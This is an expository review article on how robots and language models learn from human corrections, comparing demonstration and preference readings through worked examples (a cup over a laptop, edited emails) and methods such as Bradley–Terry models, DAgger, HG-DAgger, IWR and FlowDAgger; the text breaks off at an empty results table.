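# Learning from Human Corrections: Demonstrations or Preferences?

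## What is a correction, and what are the two ways of reading it?

A correction is a change that a person makes to a system's behaviour in response to what it did or was about to do. Learning from corrections is a form of machine learning that uses these changes to improve the system. The person supervises the system as it works and steps in when something looks wrong. Roboticists study this with people who take hold of a moving robot arm, and language researchers use the edits that translators make to machine translations and that users make to a chatbot's drafts.

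Each correction leaves a record of what the system did and what the person replaced it with, and the system's designers have to decide what that record means. They can treat the corrected behaviour as the right behaviour, which the system should copy. This is called the demonstration reading. They can also use the preference reading, which takes the correction only as evidence that the corrected behaviour is better than the original. Most earlier work on correcting robots adopts one of these two readings, according to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026).

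### A cup over a laptop, and an email

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and its planned path runs over an open laptop. A person pushes the arm aside so that the cup goes around the laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tried this task in simulation and then with ten people and a real arm. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way while the person is pushing, then returns to its old path, and the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues argue that the push is information, because people intervene when they believe the robot is doing the task wrongly.

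The counterpart in text is an assistant that turns a user's notes into a draft email, which the user edits before sending. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced a test of this kind, with the language model GPT-4 standing in for the user. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to compare several ways of learning from the same edits. Edits are appealing partly because of their low cost. Users edit because they need the email, so the data accumulate during ordinary use, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to compare outputs.

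### The parts of a correction

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) divides a correction to a robot arm's motion into four parts: the path the arm had already travelled, the moment the person intervened, the rest of the planned path, and the path along which the person led the arm instead.

The robot never followed the rest of the planned path. Wang and Fitzgerald could still look up where it would have gone, because the robot in their data followed a path fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each movement as it goes has no stored plan, so anyone who wants to compare the correction with what it replaced must first work out what the robot would have done.

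The email example divides up differently because the assistant finishes the draft before the user makes any changes, so the original behaviour exists in full. The moment of intervention is only the user's decision whether to edit the draft.

| Part | Cup | Email | Demonstration reading | Preference reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before the intervention | The path up to the push | Nothing separate from the draft | Discards it | Discards it |
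| Moment of intervention | The hand takes hold of the arm | The user decides to edit | Keeps only the situation at that moment | Keeps only the situation at that moment |
| Original behaviour from there on | The untravelled path over the laptop | The draft as the assistant wrote it | Discards it | Uses it as the worse option |
| Corrected behaviour | The path round the laptop | The email as sent | Uses it as the example to copy | Uses it as the better option |

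The table shows the simplest form of each reading, and some methods keep more information from the correction. Wang and colleagues object that both readings overlook the person's decision to step in when they did. What that timing adds is a separate question.

The two readings also differ over outputs that the person leaves unchanged. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) studies post-edits, which are machine translations corrected by a human translator. In its English–Russian training data, 5,263 of the 9,290 translations needed no change. All of these are usable examples under the demonstration reading, but none are under the preference reading, because a comparison needs two different versions.

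Both readings assume that the person had good reason to intervene, but people are not always reliable judges of this. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for some participants and 25 per cent for others. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people supervising the less competent robot tended to let real failures pass, while those supervising the more competent one were more prone to correct attempts that would have worked. An unneeded correction may do little harm to a learner that copies it, provided the shape still ends up in the right hole, but a learner that reads it as a preference will mark down a good path.

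### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation at one instant. For the arm, it consists of the joint angles and the positions of the cup and the laptop. An *action* is what the system does next, such as a small movement of the joints. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over time, so the path over the laptop and the path round it are both trajectories. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network, and it assigns a probability to every available action in each state.

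A *reward function* gives behaviour a numerical score that represents what the person wants. Losey and colleagues build theirs by adding up weighted features of a trajectory, including its length and whether it passes over the laptop. At first only length has any weight, so the robot heads straight across. The person knows how much the laptop matters but has never written down its weight, so the robot has to estimate it from the person's pushes.

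These terms apply loosely to text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from people's judgements, treats the user's prompt as the state and the model's whole response as a single action. Alternatively, the state can be the prompt plus the text so far, and the action can be the next token (a word or piece of a word). Both levels matter here because the usual training method for the demonstration reading works token by token, while the methods for the preference reading score whole responses.

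*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to make the recorded human actions more likely. For each state along the corrected path, training raises the probability of the movement the person made there. With text, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, and it raises the probability of each token in the edited email given the tokens before it. A *preference pair* is two behaviours from the same starting point, with one marked as better. The path round the laptop and the path over it are a preference pair, as are the edited email and the draft.

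### From rewards to choices: the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair contains no scores, so a learner that wants to estimate rewards needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

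P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the path round the laptop has a reward 1 point higher than the path over it. The formula then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the person chooses the path round the laptop. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. Training reverses this calculation, starting from the recorded choices and searching for rewards that would have made them likely.

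In the model, the chance of human error falls towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) thought that raters sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* they added a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Rewards of 1 and 0 give 0.73, as do rewards of 101 and 100. Rewards fitted this way can therefore rank behaviours and measure how far apart they are, but the scale has no fixed zero and no point that marks where behaviour becomes good enough.

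### Neither a plain demonstration nor a plain comparison

The two readings are named after demonstrations and preferences, two older kinds of feedback that both differ from corrections. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. To give a demonstration, the teacher guides the passive arm through the entire task. To give a correction, the teacher lets the arm work by itself and adjusts only the part where the leg goes on at the wrong angle. To give a preference, the teacher watches several attempts and ranks them.

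People who demonstrate a task from scratch decide how the whole task goes, whereas people who correct a robot must act from a situation it has already chosen. By the time the person reaches for the arm, the cup may be at the edge of the laptop, and the best way out from there could be a path that nobody would pick from the start. Wang and Fitzgerald use this point to argue against treating corrections as demonstrations, because a correction may be an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do, without being the behaviour the person would want overall.

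Ordinary comparisons require much less of people. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and they did not have to be able to produce either clip. This let the group teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to demonstrate.

A person making a correction has to create the better option. Berger and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary comparison by the order of events: in a comparison, a person judges two existing outputs, whereas in post-editing, the translator first judges that the machine's version falls short and then writes a better one. They argue that this makes post-edits reliable preferences "by construction". That reliability matters to them because an earlier study by Kreutzer and colleagues found that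 raters agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when scoring them on a five-point scale. Of two plausible translations, one may be more fluent while the other has better terminology.

The argument is persuasive for professional translators, who control every word they change, but weaker for people who correct a robot arm by hand. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and alters its posture. The person may well prefer the new path overall but have wanted to change only its position relative to the laptop. A learner can fit the correction perfectly and still conclude that the person cares about the table edge rather than the laptop.

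### Why the choice matters

Suppose the assistant drafts an email with the wrong date, a stiff tone and two paragraphs too many. The user is in a hurry, so they fix only the date and send it. Under the demonstration reading, training makes the whole sent email more likely, including the stiff tone and the extra paragraphs. Misra and colleagues consider the preference reading for this reason. Users may only partly improve a draft, and a model that copies the result can fall well short of what they want. Their experiments include a simulated "weak user" who edits for only some of their wishes each time, for example by shortening a draft without changing its tone.

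Under the preference reading, the same edit teaches the learner mainly about the date. The tone and the extra paragraphs are the same in both versions, so they largely cancel when the learner takes the difference between the two rewards. The edit therefore neither encourages the learner to write stiffly nor indicates that stiffness is a fault.

Whatever the draft got right cancels in the same way, and so does any indication of how good the final email is. Suppose each fault lowers an email's score by one point. Editing a draft from three faults to two produces a gap of 1, and so does editing another from one fault to none. The Bradley–Terry probability is 0.73 in both cases, even though the first email still has two faults and the second has none. Berger and colleagues describe a related limit in training: a model can learn to rank the edited text above the original but still hardly ever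 produce either.

A learner that reads a correction as a preference keeps only the ranking of the corrected version above the original. How much information this loses depends on how thoroughly the person edited. If a translator reworked a sentence until it was fit to publish, the result is close to an ideal answer, and keeping only the ranking discards much of that work. If a hurried user changed one date, the ranking may be all that the edit can safely support.

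## What does each reading imply about what the person wants?

When a person steers the cup around the laptop, the learner sees only the route they took. How much the correction reveals depends on what other routes they could have chosen. If they could have sent the cup anywhere, choosing this route is strong evidence that they like it. If their only alternative was to let the robot carry on, the correction shows little more than that they disliked the robot's plan.

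### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general theory on this idea. They treat many kinds of feedback, from demonstrations to switching the robot off, as choices. The person picks an option c from a *choice set*, which holds the options the learner assumes they were choosing among. Better options are more likely picks:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β × r(x)) over every option x in the choice set]

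Here r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that c leads to. For a demonstration, that behaviour is the demonstrated path. Pressing the off switch has no path of its own, so Jeon and colleagues score it as the path on which the robot stops and stays put. β measures how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

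As before, the learner works backwards from the person's choice, using the formula to assign more probability to the candidate reward functions that make that choice likely.

Jeon and colleagues describe three kinds of feedback that could all apply to the same hand moving the same cup. The three kinds differ mainly in their choice sets.

| Kind of feedback | Options the learner assumes the person had | For the cup |
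|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Any route across the table |
| Correction | Every change to the arm's position at the moment of the push, with a smoothing rule to extend it to a whole path | Any shove from where the arm was |
| Improvement | The original trajectory and the improved one | Over the laptop, or round it |

"Improvement" is another name for the preference reading, and "correction" in the narrower sense falls between the two readings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adopts the same theory but lets a correction turn the original path into any other path, which makes the choice set as large as a demonstration's. To interpret a correction, the designer therefore has to decide what else the person could have done.

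In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room to a goal, and there is a rug in the way. If a person compares two routes and chooses the one around the rug over the one across it, the robot learns to keep off the rug but learns nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. If the person instead demonstrates the route around the rug, the assumed alternatives include routes that never reach the goal, so the robot can also infer that reaching the goal is good.

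The type of feedback a person chooses can also indicate what they want. Jeon and colleagues, for example, treat a person's decision to correct a robot rather than switch it off as evidence. In their simulations, a robot that took this choice into account narrowed down the reward faster, but it did worse when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random.

### Four paths and one correction

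In this example, the robot can take four routes across the table. A is its original path over the laptop. B is the corrected path, round the front of the laptop. C goes round the back, over a pile of papers, and D clips the laptop's corner. The learner has two hypotheses about the person, R1 and R2, and initially considers them equally likely. Under R1, the person minds the papers as much as the laptop, so B scores 1 and the other three score 0. R2 is the same except that C scores 3, because the papers are scrap and the back route keeps the cup well away from the keyboard. β is 1.

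Under the preference reading, the learner computes only the probability that the person would choose B over A. B is one point ahead of A under both hypotheses, so this probability is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, in each case. The correction therefore leaves the odds between the hypotheses at 50/50.

Under the demonstration reading, the person could have shown any of the four routes. R1 gives B a probability of e / (e + 3), or about 0.475. Under R2, route C adds e³, about 20, to the denominator, and the probability of B drops to about 0.110. The learner's belief in R1 rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.110), or about 81 per cent, because a person who liked C best would probably have shown C.

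Now suppose the cup had already reached the front of the laptop when the person took hold of the arm. C was no longer possible, so the real choice set was A, B and D. B then has a probability of e / (e + 2) under both hypotheses, and the odds return to 50/50.

| Assumed choice set | Probability of B under R1 | Probability of B under R2 | Resulting belief in R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (preference reading) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% |
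| A, B, C, D (demonstration reading) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 81% |
| A, B, D (what was within reach) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 50% |

The learner infers more from a single correction under the demonstration reading because it treats every route the person did not take as one they rejected. If the person was free to take C, this inference is sound, and a learner that uses the preference reading ignores good evidence. If something prevented the person from taking C, the demonstration reading leads the learner to infer wrongly that they preferred not to.

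The same holds for text. Training that raises the probability of the sent email takes probability away from everything else the assistant might have written, as if the user had considered and rejected all of it, even though a user with only a minute to spare could make only small edits.

### When the learner assumes the wrong choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake in general. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

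Mistakes about which options a person had can be classified in two ways. The first is by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one. It can omit options the person had, include options they didn't have, or do both. The second is by whether the person had access to the best option across the two sets.

To measure the damage, they simulated a robot crossing small grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from the person's real choice set, and the robot interpreted it twice, once with the real set and once with a wrong one. *Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by acting on the wrong interpretation instead of the right one. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The table gives the mean regret over 24 cases of each kind.

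| Assumed choice set | The person had the best option | The best option was only in the assumed set |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real one | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Larger than the real one | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Overlapping with it | −0.001 | 2.059 |

Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every category. The exception is the bottom right-hand corner, where regret reached 24.7 in one case. There, the person's pick can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one such case, the simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained only shorter routes with less lava, so it wrongly concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, when the opposite was true.

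A theorem partly explains the near-zero figures in the left-hand column. If the person would pick the same option from either set, and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round, the expected regret is exactly zero, because every case in which the mistake hurts has a mirror image in which it helps by the same amount. Corrections do not fit these conditions well. A learner that uses the demonstration reading always errs towards the larger set, so the mirror-image cases never arise. And a person who would have chosen C if it had been within reach does not pick the same option from both sets.

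In the four-path example, the demonstration reading assumes too large a set. If R1 is true, B was the best route, and the mistake happens to push the learner towards the truth. If R2 is true, the best route was out of reach, and the mistake is of the kind that had a mean regret of 0.228. The preference reading assumes too small a set, a mistake that had a mean regret of 0.04 in the simulations. This gap slightly favours the preference reading, but 24 noisy cases on toy grids are too few to rely on.

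Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards a large choice set because this makes the worst category rarer. For corrections, this advice favours the demonstration reading. It works well when the best behaviour was usually available to the person, but less well when people step in late, after the robot has closed off the better routes. Even a modest error about which options the person considered can lead to high regret. In another grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided the lava. The robot assumed they had considered that route too, and its regret was 0.666.

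The preference reading can also go badly wrong because it assumes that the person knew what they were turning down. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who made unneeded corrections thought they were choosing between their correction and a failure, but the learner recorded a choice between the correction and a success. If the correction was the clumsier of the two, the person chose the worst option in the assumed set, which is the pattern behind Freedman and colleagues' largest errors. This is less of a risk with text, because the user can see the whole draft.

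### When the two readings agree

As β grows, people make fewer mistakes, and in the limit they always pick the best option. A demonstration is then equivalent to a list of preferences in which the demonstrated path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. In the four-path example, if a flawless person demonstrates B, the learner can infer that B is at least as good as A, C and D. If the learner instead reads a correction from A to B as a preference, it can infer only that B is at least as good as A. It would need two more corrections, from C to B and from D to B, to get the other comparisons. For a flawless person, the two readings therefore differ only in how many comparisons the learner takes from each correction.

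*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to measure how much different kinds of feedback reveal. It models a correction as a choice between two options, as in the preference reading, and counts how many reward functions remain possible after each piece of feedback. In the grid world it examined, demonstrations left the fewest at every amount of feedback from 1 to 20 pieces. Comparisons between arbitrary pairs of paths left nearly as few by 15 to 20 pieces. With corrections, the number levelled off well before that, because the two paths in a correction always share a starting point and new corrections tend to repeat what earlier ones showed.

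The order changes with unlimited feedback, when comparisons narrow down the reward most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Demonstrations only show that the best path is better than the others, however many a person gives, so the learner never finds out which of two mediocre paths is worse. Corrections can show this when a person turns a terrible path into a poor one. The advantage of the demonstration reading is therefore largest when corrections are scarce.

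Larian and colleagues also combined feedback types. Their teacher is a program that has access to the true reward and chooses which layouts to teach in and what feedback to give. It taught two grid-world tasks, each with 50 layouts, ten of which the learner never saw during teaching. Demonstrations plus one other type of feedback brought regret on the unseen layouts close to zero. But single types of feedback did about as well when the teacher chose the layouts carefully, so the experiment supports varying the situations more strongly than it supports mixing feedback types.

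The same paper proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, which is why variety matters. If the table has only a laptop on it, no number of corrections will teach the robot how the person feels about carrying coffee over a phone. All of this assumes a teacher who never errs, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a simulated robot choose what to ask for. Demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that this order depends on how reliable people are. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable (high β), and comparisons were more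 informative when they were less reliable (low β).

### Objections to the noisy-choice model

These calculations all assume that human error follows the exponential formula. Jeon and colleagues justify this assumption with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. If the learner knows only how far people fall short of the best option on average, the exponential formula is the one that adds no further assumptions about their choices.

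*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the formula from axioms instead. The most important axiom requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Pitis proposes the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, and does not claim that people follow them. The axioms also determine the exponential formula uniquely only when there are at least three options. They therefore leave the formula open for the preference reading, which has only two. The demonstration reading has many options, but the axiom about relative odds is hard to defend when there are many paths.

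Near-duplicates cause the trouble. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route round an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. They then showed other participants the same grid with two more routes on the right, both similar to the one already there. The standard formula counts these as new options and predicts that only 23 per cent will go left, but 41 per cent did.

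This matters for anyone who reads a correction as a demonstration, because many paths through space are nearly identical. Adding ten near-copies of D, a route that is worthless under both hypotheses, to the four-path example lowers the learner's belief in R1 from 81 to 69 per cent, although nothing about the person has changed. Bobu and colleagues propose giving less weight to paths that resemble many others. Their model predicted 47.5 per cent for the second grid, much nearer to what people did. However, the model needs a measure of which paths people regard as similar, and it gave less consistent results than the standard formula when the researchers pooled demonstrations from 12 people.

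Comparing only two options avoids most of this, though not all. Pitis cites work by Xu and colleagues in which reward models trained on pairs still ranked answers wrongly when the candidates included many near-copies of one kind of answer.

Another objection is that people's mistakes are systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the standard model treats every departure from the reward as random noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only four steps ahead. They walk to a poor reward nearby because a better one is too far away for them to see, and a robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is not much worse. In that paper's experiments, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than irrationality that the robot knew about. The example is also a case of a wrong choice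 set, since the robot counts an option that the person never saw.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it is always possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but from whom the learner infers a badly wrong reward. The construction is contrived, because the person's small deviations must fall on exactly the actions in the learner's data. Under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models do lead to better rewards. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

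People may also care about things the reward leaves out. Wang and colleagues found that more precise corrections took more physical effort, so a person who makes a rough correction may have wanted a better path but been saving their strength. Jeon and colleagues note that a designer can add effort to the formula as a penalty.

Adding a cost will not help if no single reward function fits the person's choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how this can happen when people attend closely to some comparisons and skim others. If one reward function fit all the choices, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, but with uneven attention they generally don't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests starting instead from resource rationality, which models people as making good use of limited time and attention.

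The most practical reply is to stop treating β as a constant. Many systems set it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues estimate it separately for each type of feedback by first asking people to give feedback on a reward the robot already knows. This improved the inferred rewards even when people's errors were systematic. They also found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it, because the robot gives too much weight to people's mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β from one comparison to the next, so the learner gives less weight to choices that bias is likely to have affected.

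Choosing a better β does not fix the error caused by a wrong choice set. In the four-path example, when C is out of reach and the learner does not know it, setting β to 2 raises the learner's belief in R1 to 98 per cent, while setting it to 0.5 lowers the belief to 64 per cent. The belief returns to 50 per cent only at β = 0, where the learner ignores the correction.

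## How does a system learn from corrections as demonstrations?

Under the demonstration reading, each instant of the corrected path gives the learner one training example: the state s and the action a that the person took there. For continuous actions, such as joint movements, behaviour cloning usually minimises the squared distance between a and the policy's own action, π(s):

loss = average of ‖π(s) − a‖²

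When the policy assigns a probability to each action, as a language model does with tokens, the usual loss function is the average of −log π(a | s), called the log loss. Supervised fine-tuning on edited emails minimises this loss.

Neither formula includes the original behaviour. Corrections add to ordinary demonstrations examples from states that the system itself reached, and most of the methods below differ in how they collect and use those states.

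### Compounding error

Suppose a robot learns to carry the cup only from complete demonstrations. The person never lets the cup drift to the edge of the laptop, so the data contain no example of what to do there. The robot copies imperfectly, which leads to compounding error, in which a small drift takes the robot to states slightly unlike those in the data, where its next action is likely to be worse.

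Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. A task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. In the states that the expert visits, the policy differs from the expert with probability ε. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error of 0.01 per step over 100 steps, the last term is 100, which is the largest possible loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In the worst case, one mistake ruins every step from then on. The policy then has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake and loses about 37 of its 100 steps on average. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the policy would lose an average of one step.

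Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to get close to that second figure:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones a first policy from the result.
2. This policy runs the system, while the expert labels every state it visits with the action they would have taken.
3. The learner adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
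4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for many rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies can reach states that no competent policy would visit. The designer can therefore let the expert's action override the policy's at a random fraction of steps, and shrink that fraction each round. Ross and colleagues found that setting the fraction to zero after the first round often worked best.

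With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy for which

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the states that the successive policies visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1 and the same figures as before, the middle term is 1 instead of 100. The improvement depends on u being small. A cup that drifts off course adds little to the cost if the expert can steer it back, but spilling coffee on the keyboard adds much more because the expert can't undo it. In the worst case u grows with T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. The two values of ε also refer to different states, and DAgger's wider range may be harder for the same network to fit.

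Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the contrast between cloning and DAgger is smaller than the T²ε bound suggests. That bound assumes a given error per step, but a designer controls the number of demonstrations, n. If cloning uses the log loss and a single network handles all time steps, the shortfall from the expert is at most proportional to T/n. The older analysis gave T²/n, which is a hundred times larger for a 100-step task. Their proof avoids adding up errors step by step by bounding the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere along a trajectory. DAgger's guarantee is also proportional to T/n when mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert during learning cannot improve on log-loss cloning.

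The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state and a network that can represent the expert exactly. People who correct robots are unlikely to meet either condition. Someone may go around the left of the laptop one day and the right the next, and may hear the coffee slosh, which a robot with only a camera cannot. If the expert varies, the shortfall can again grow quadratically with the length of the task. When Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but the expert in both tests was a trained program. They think that interactive methods probably help in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

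### Letting the person decide when to take over

People find it awkward to give DAgger its labels because they have to name the right action at every instant while the robot does something else. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task with 20 commands per second needs 600 labels for each attempt. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feedback to steer. If the car responds to the wheel only some of the time, it feels like a delay to the driver, who may overcorrect, and the learner then copies the overcorrection.

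Their alternative, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, leaves the robot in charge until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person takes full control, brings it back to safety and then hands control back. If g is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise, the system executes

action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

The learner adds only the states with g = 1, and the person's actions in them, to its training data. It then retrains on all the data gathered so far, including the initial demonstrations.

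Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same 10,000 labels and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay had begun to spoil the labels. They also tested the methods on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the real car for statistical confidence.

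DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every state the policy visits, so it doesn't hold under human gating, where a person decides when to intervene. If the person notices a problem late, the learner gets examples of how to recover from it but not of how to avoid it.

### Giving takeovers more weight

HG-DAgger discards the data recorded while the robot acts on its own. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this is risky for tasks with fine contact, because a policy retrained without its own recent actions can change a lot and start making new mistakes. They also think the timing of takeovers is informative. A robot making coffee has plenty of room for error as it crosses the table but very little as it pushes the pod into the machine. People tend to take over near such bottlenecks and hand back control once the robot is through, so their takeovers show where the hard parts are and how to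 get past them.

Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), keeps the robot's data in one set and the takeovers in another, and draws equally from both:

loss = average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over takeovers + average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the robot's own actions

If the robot recorded 9,000 instants and the person 1,000, each of the person's instants counts nine times as much as each of the robot's. The robot's own actions keep the new policy close to the old one.

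Mandlekar and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, using equal amounts of human data. One operator worked on threading a rod through a ring, and three worked on a task with a coffee machine.

| Training data and method | Success, threading | Success, coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
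| Takeovers and robot data, without balancing | 74.7% | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Most of the gain seems to come from how IWR uses the data. When the researchers applied IWR to the data operators had collected with HG-DAgger, it still reached 87.3 and 85.6 per cent. All these scores come from the best version of each policy saved during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

An obvious weakness of IWR is that when the learner copies the robot's own actions, it also copies whatever the robot was doing just before the person stepped in.

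### Learning the difference

Another way to protect what a policy already does well is to leave it alone and train a small second network to adjust it. The robot executes

action = base action + Δ(s)

and the learner trains Δ to predict the person's action minus the base action. This is still behaviour cloning, since a Δ that matches the difference makes the sum match what the person did. The base action is only the point from which the learner measures.

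*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a robot arm. The policy keeps running during a correction, and the person pushes on a handle through which they can feel the motion the policy is commanding. A button marks when each correction starts and ends. Outside these corrections, the learner mostly sets the target for Δ to zero, treating the person's inaction as approval.

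The arm had to flip books upright on a shelf and fit a belt round two pulleys. The base policy, trained on 150 demonstrations of each task, succeeded 40 per cent of the time on the books and 20 per cent on the belt. Fifty episodes of corrections raised those rates by 60 and 50 percentage points. Retraining the base policy on the old and new data together made little difference, because the old data outweighed the new. Fine-tuning it on the corrections alone lowered its success rate by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt, averaged over the different ways of collecting corrections.

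The second network also had a force sensor, which the base policy lacked, so these figures do not isolate the effect of learning the difference. The network beat the best method without force sensing by 45 and 20 points. Each score comes from 20 trials.

Xu and colleagues also varied which moments the learner saw most often. Sampling more heavily from the moments just after a correction began improved results on the book task. Success fell when the extra sampling also covered the moments just before the correction, because the robot was usually already going wrong by then. This reflects the same weakness as in IWR and suggests that a person's inaction in the seconds before they intervene is poor evidence of approval.

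### Correcting the current generation of robot policies

Squared error works poorly when several actions are equally good. If people carry the cup round the left of the laptop half the time and round the right the other half, the action with the smallest average error is the mean of the two, which goes over the laptop. Many current policies avoid this by turning random noise into actions, so that different noise can lead to different routes. Diffusion policies remove the noise in steps, while flow-matching policies learn a velocity that carries the noise to an action. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction, often generate movements in one of these ways.

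To train a flow-matching policy f, the learner mixes a noise sample x₀ with the person's action a to get x = (1 − k)x₀ + ka, where k lies between 0 and 1. It then minimises

loss = average of ‖f(x, k, s) − (a − x₀)‖²

This is also cloning, so a designer could add corrections to the data and continue training. But large policies can then forget tasks they had already learned. In *FlowDAgger*, Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of a simulated hammering task. Its success rate at hammering rose from 40 to 80 per cent, but its average on five other tasks fell from 96 to 2 per cent.

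FlowDAgger leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters the noise it starts from. In a given state, the noise completely determines the action, so when a person makes a correction, the algorithm runs the model backwards, step by step, to find the noise that would have produced the person's action. A small network learns to supply that noise in similar states. As in IWR, half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the robot's own behaviour, but FlowDAgger uses only successful runs for the robot's half.

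Murray and colleagues gave each method 50 extra runs or demonstrations on each of 12 simulated tasks. They also checked how each method performed on the five other tasks after it had learned to hammer.

| Method | Average success on 12 tasks | Average on five other tasks after learning to hammer |
|---|---|---|
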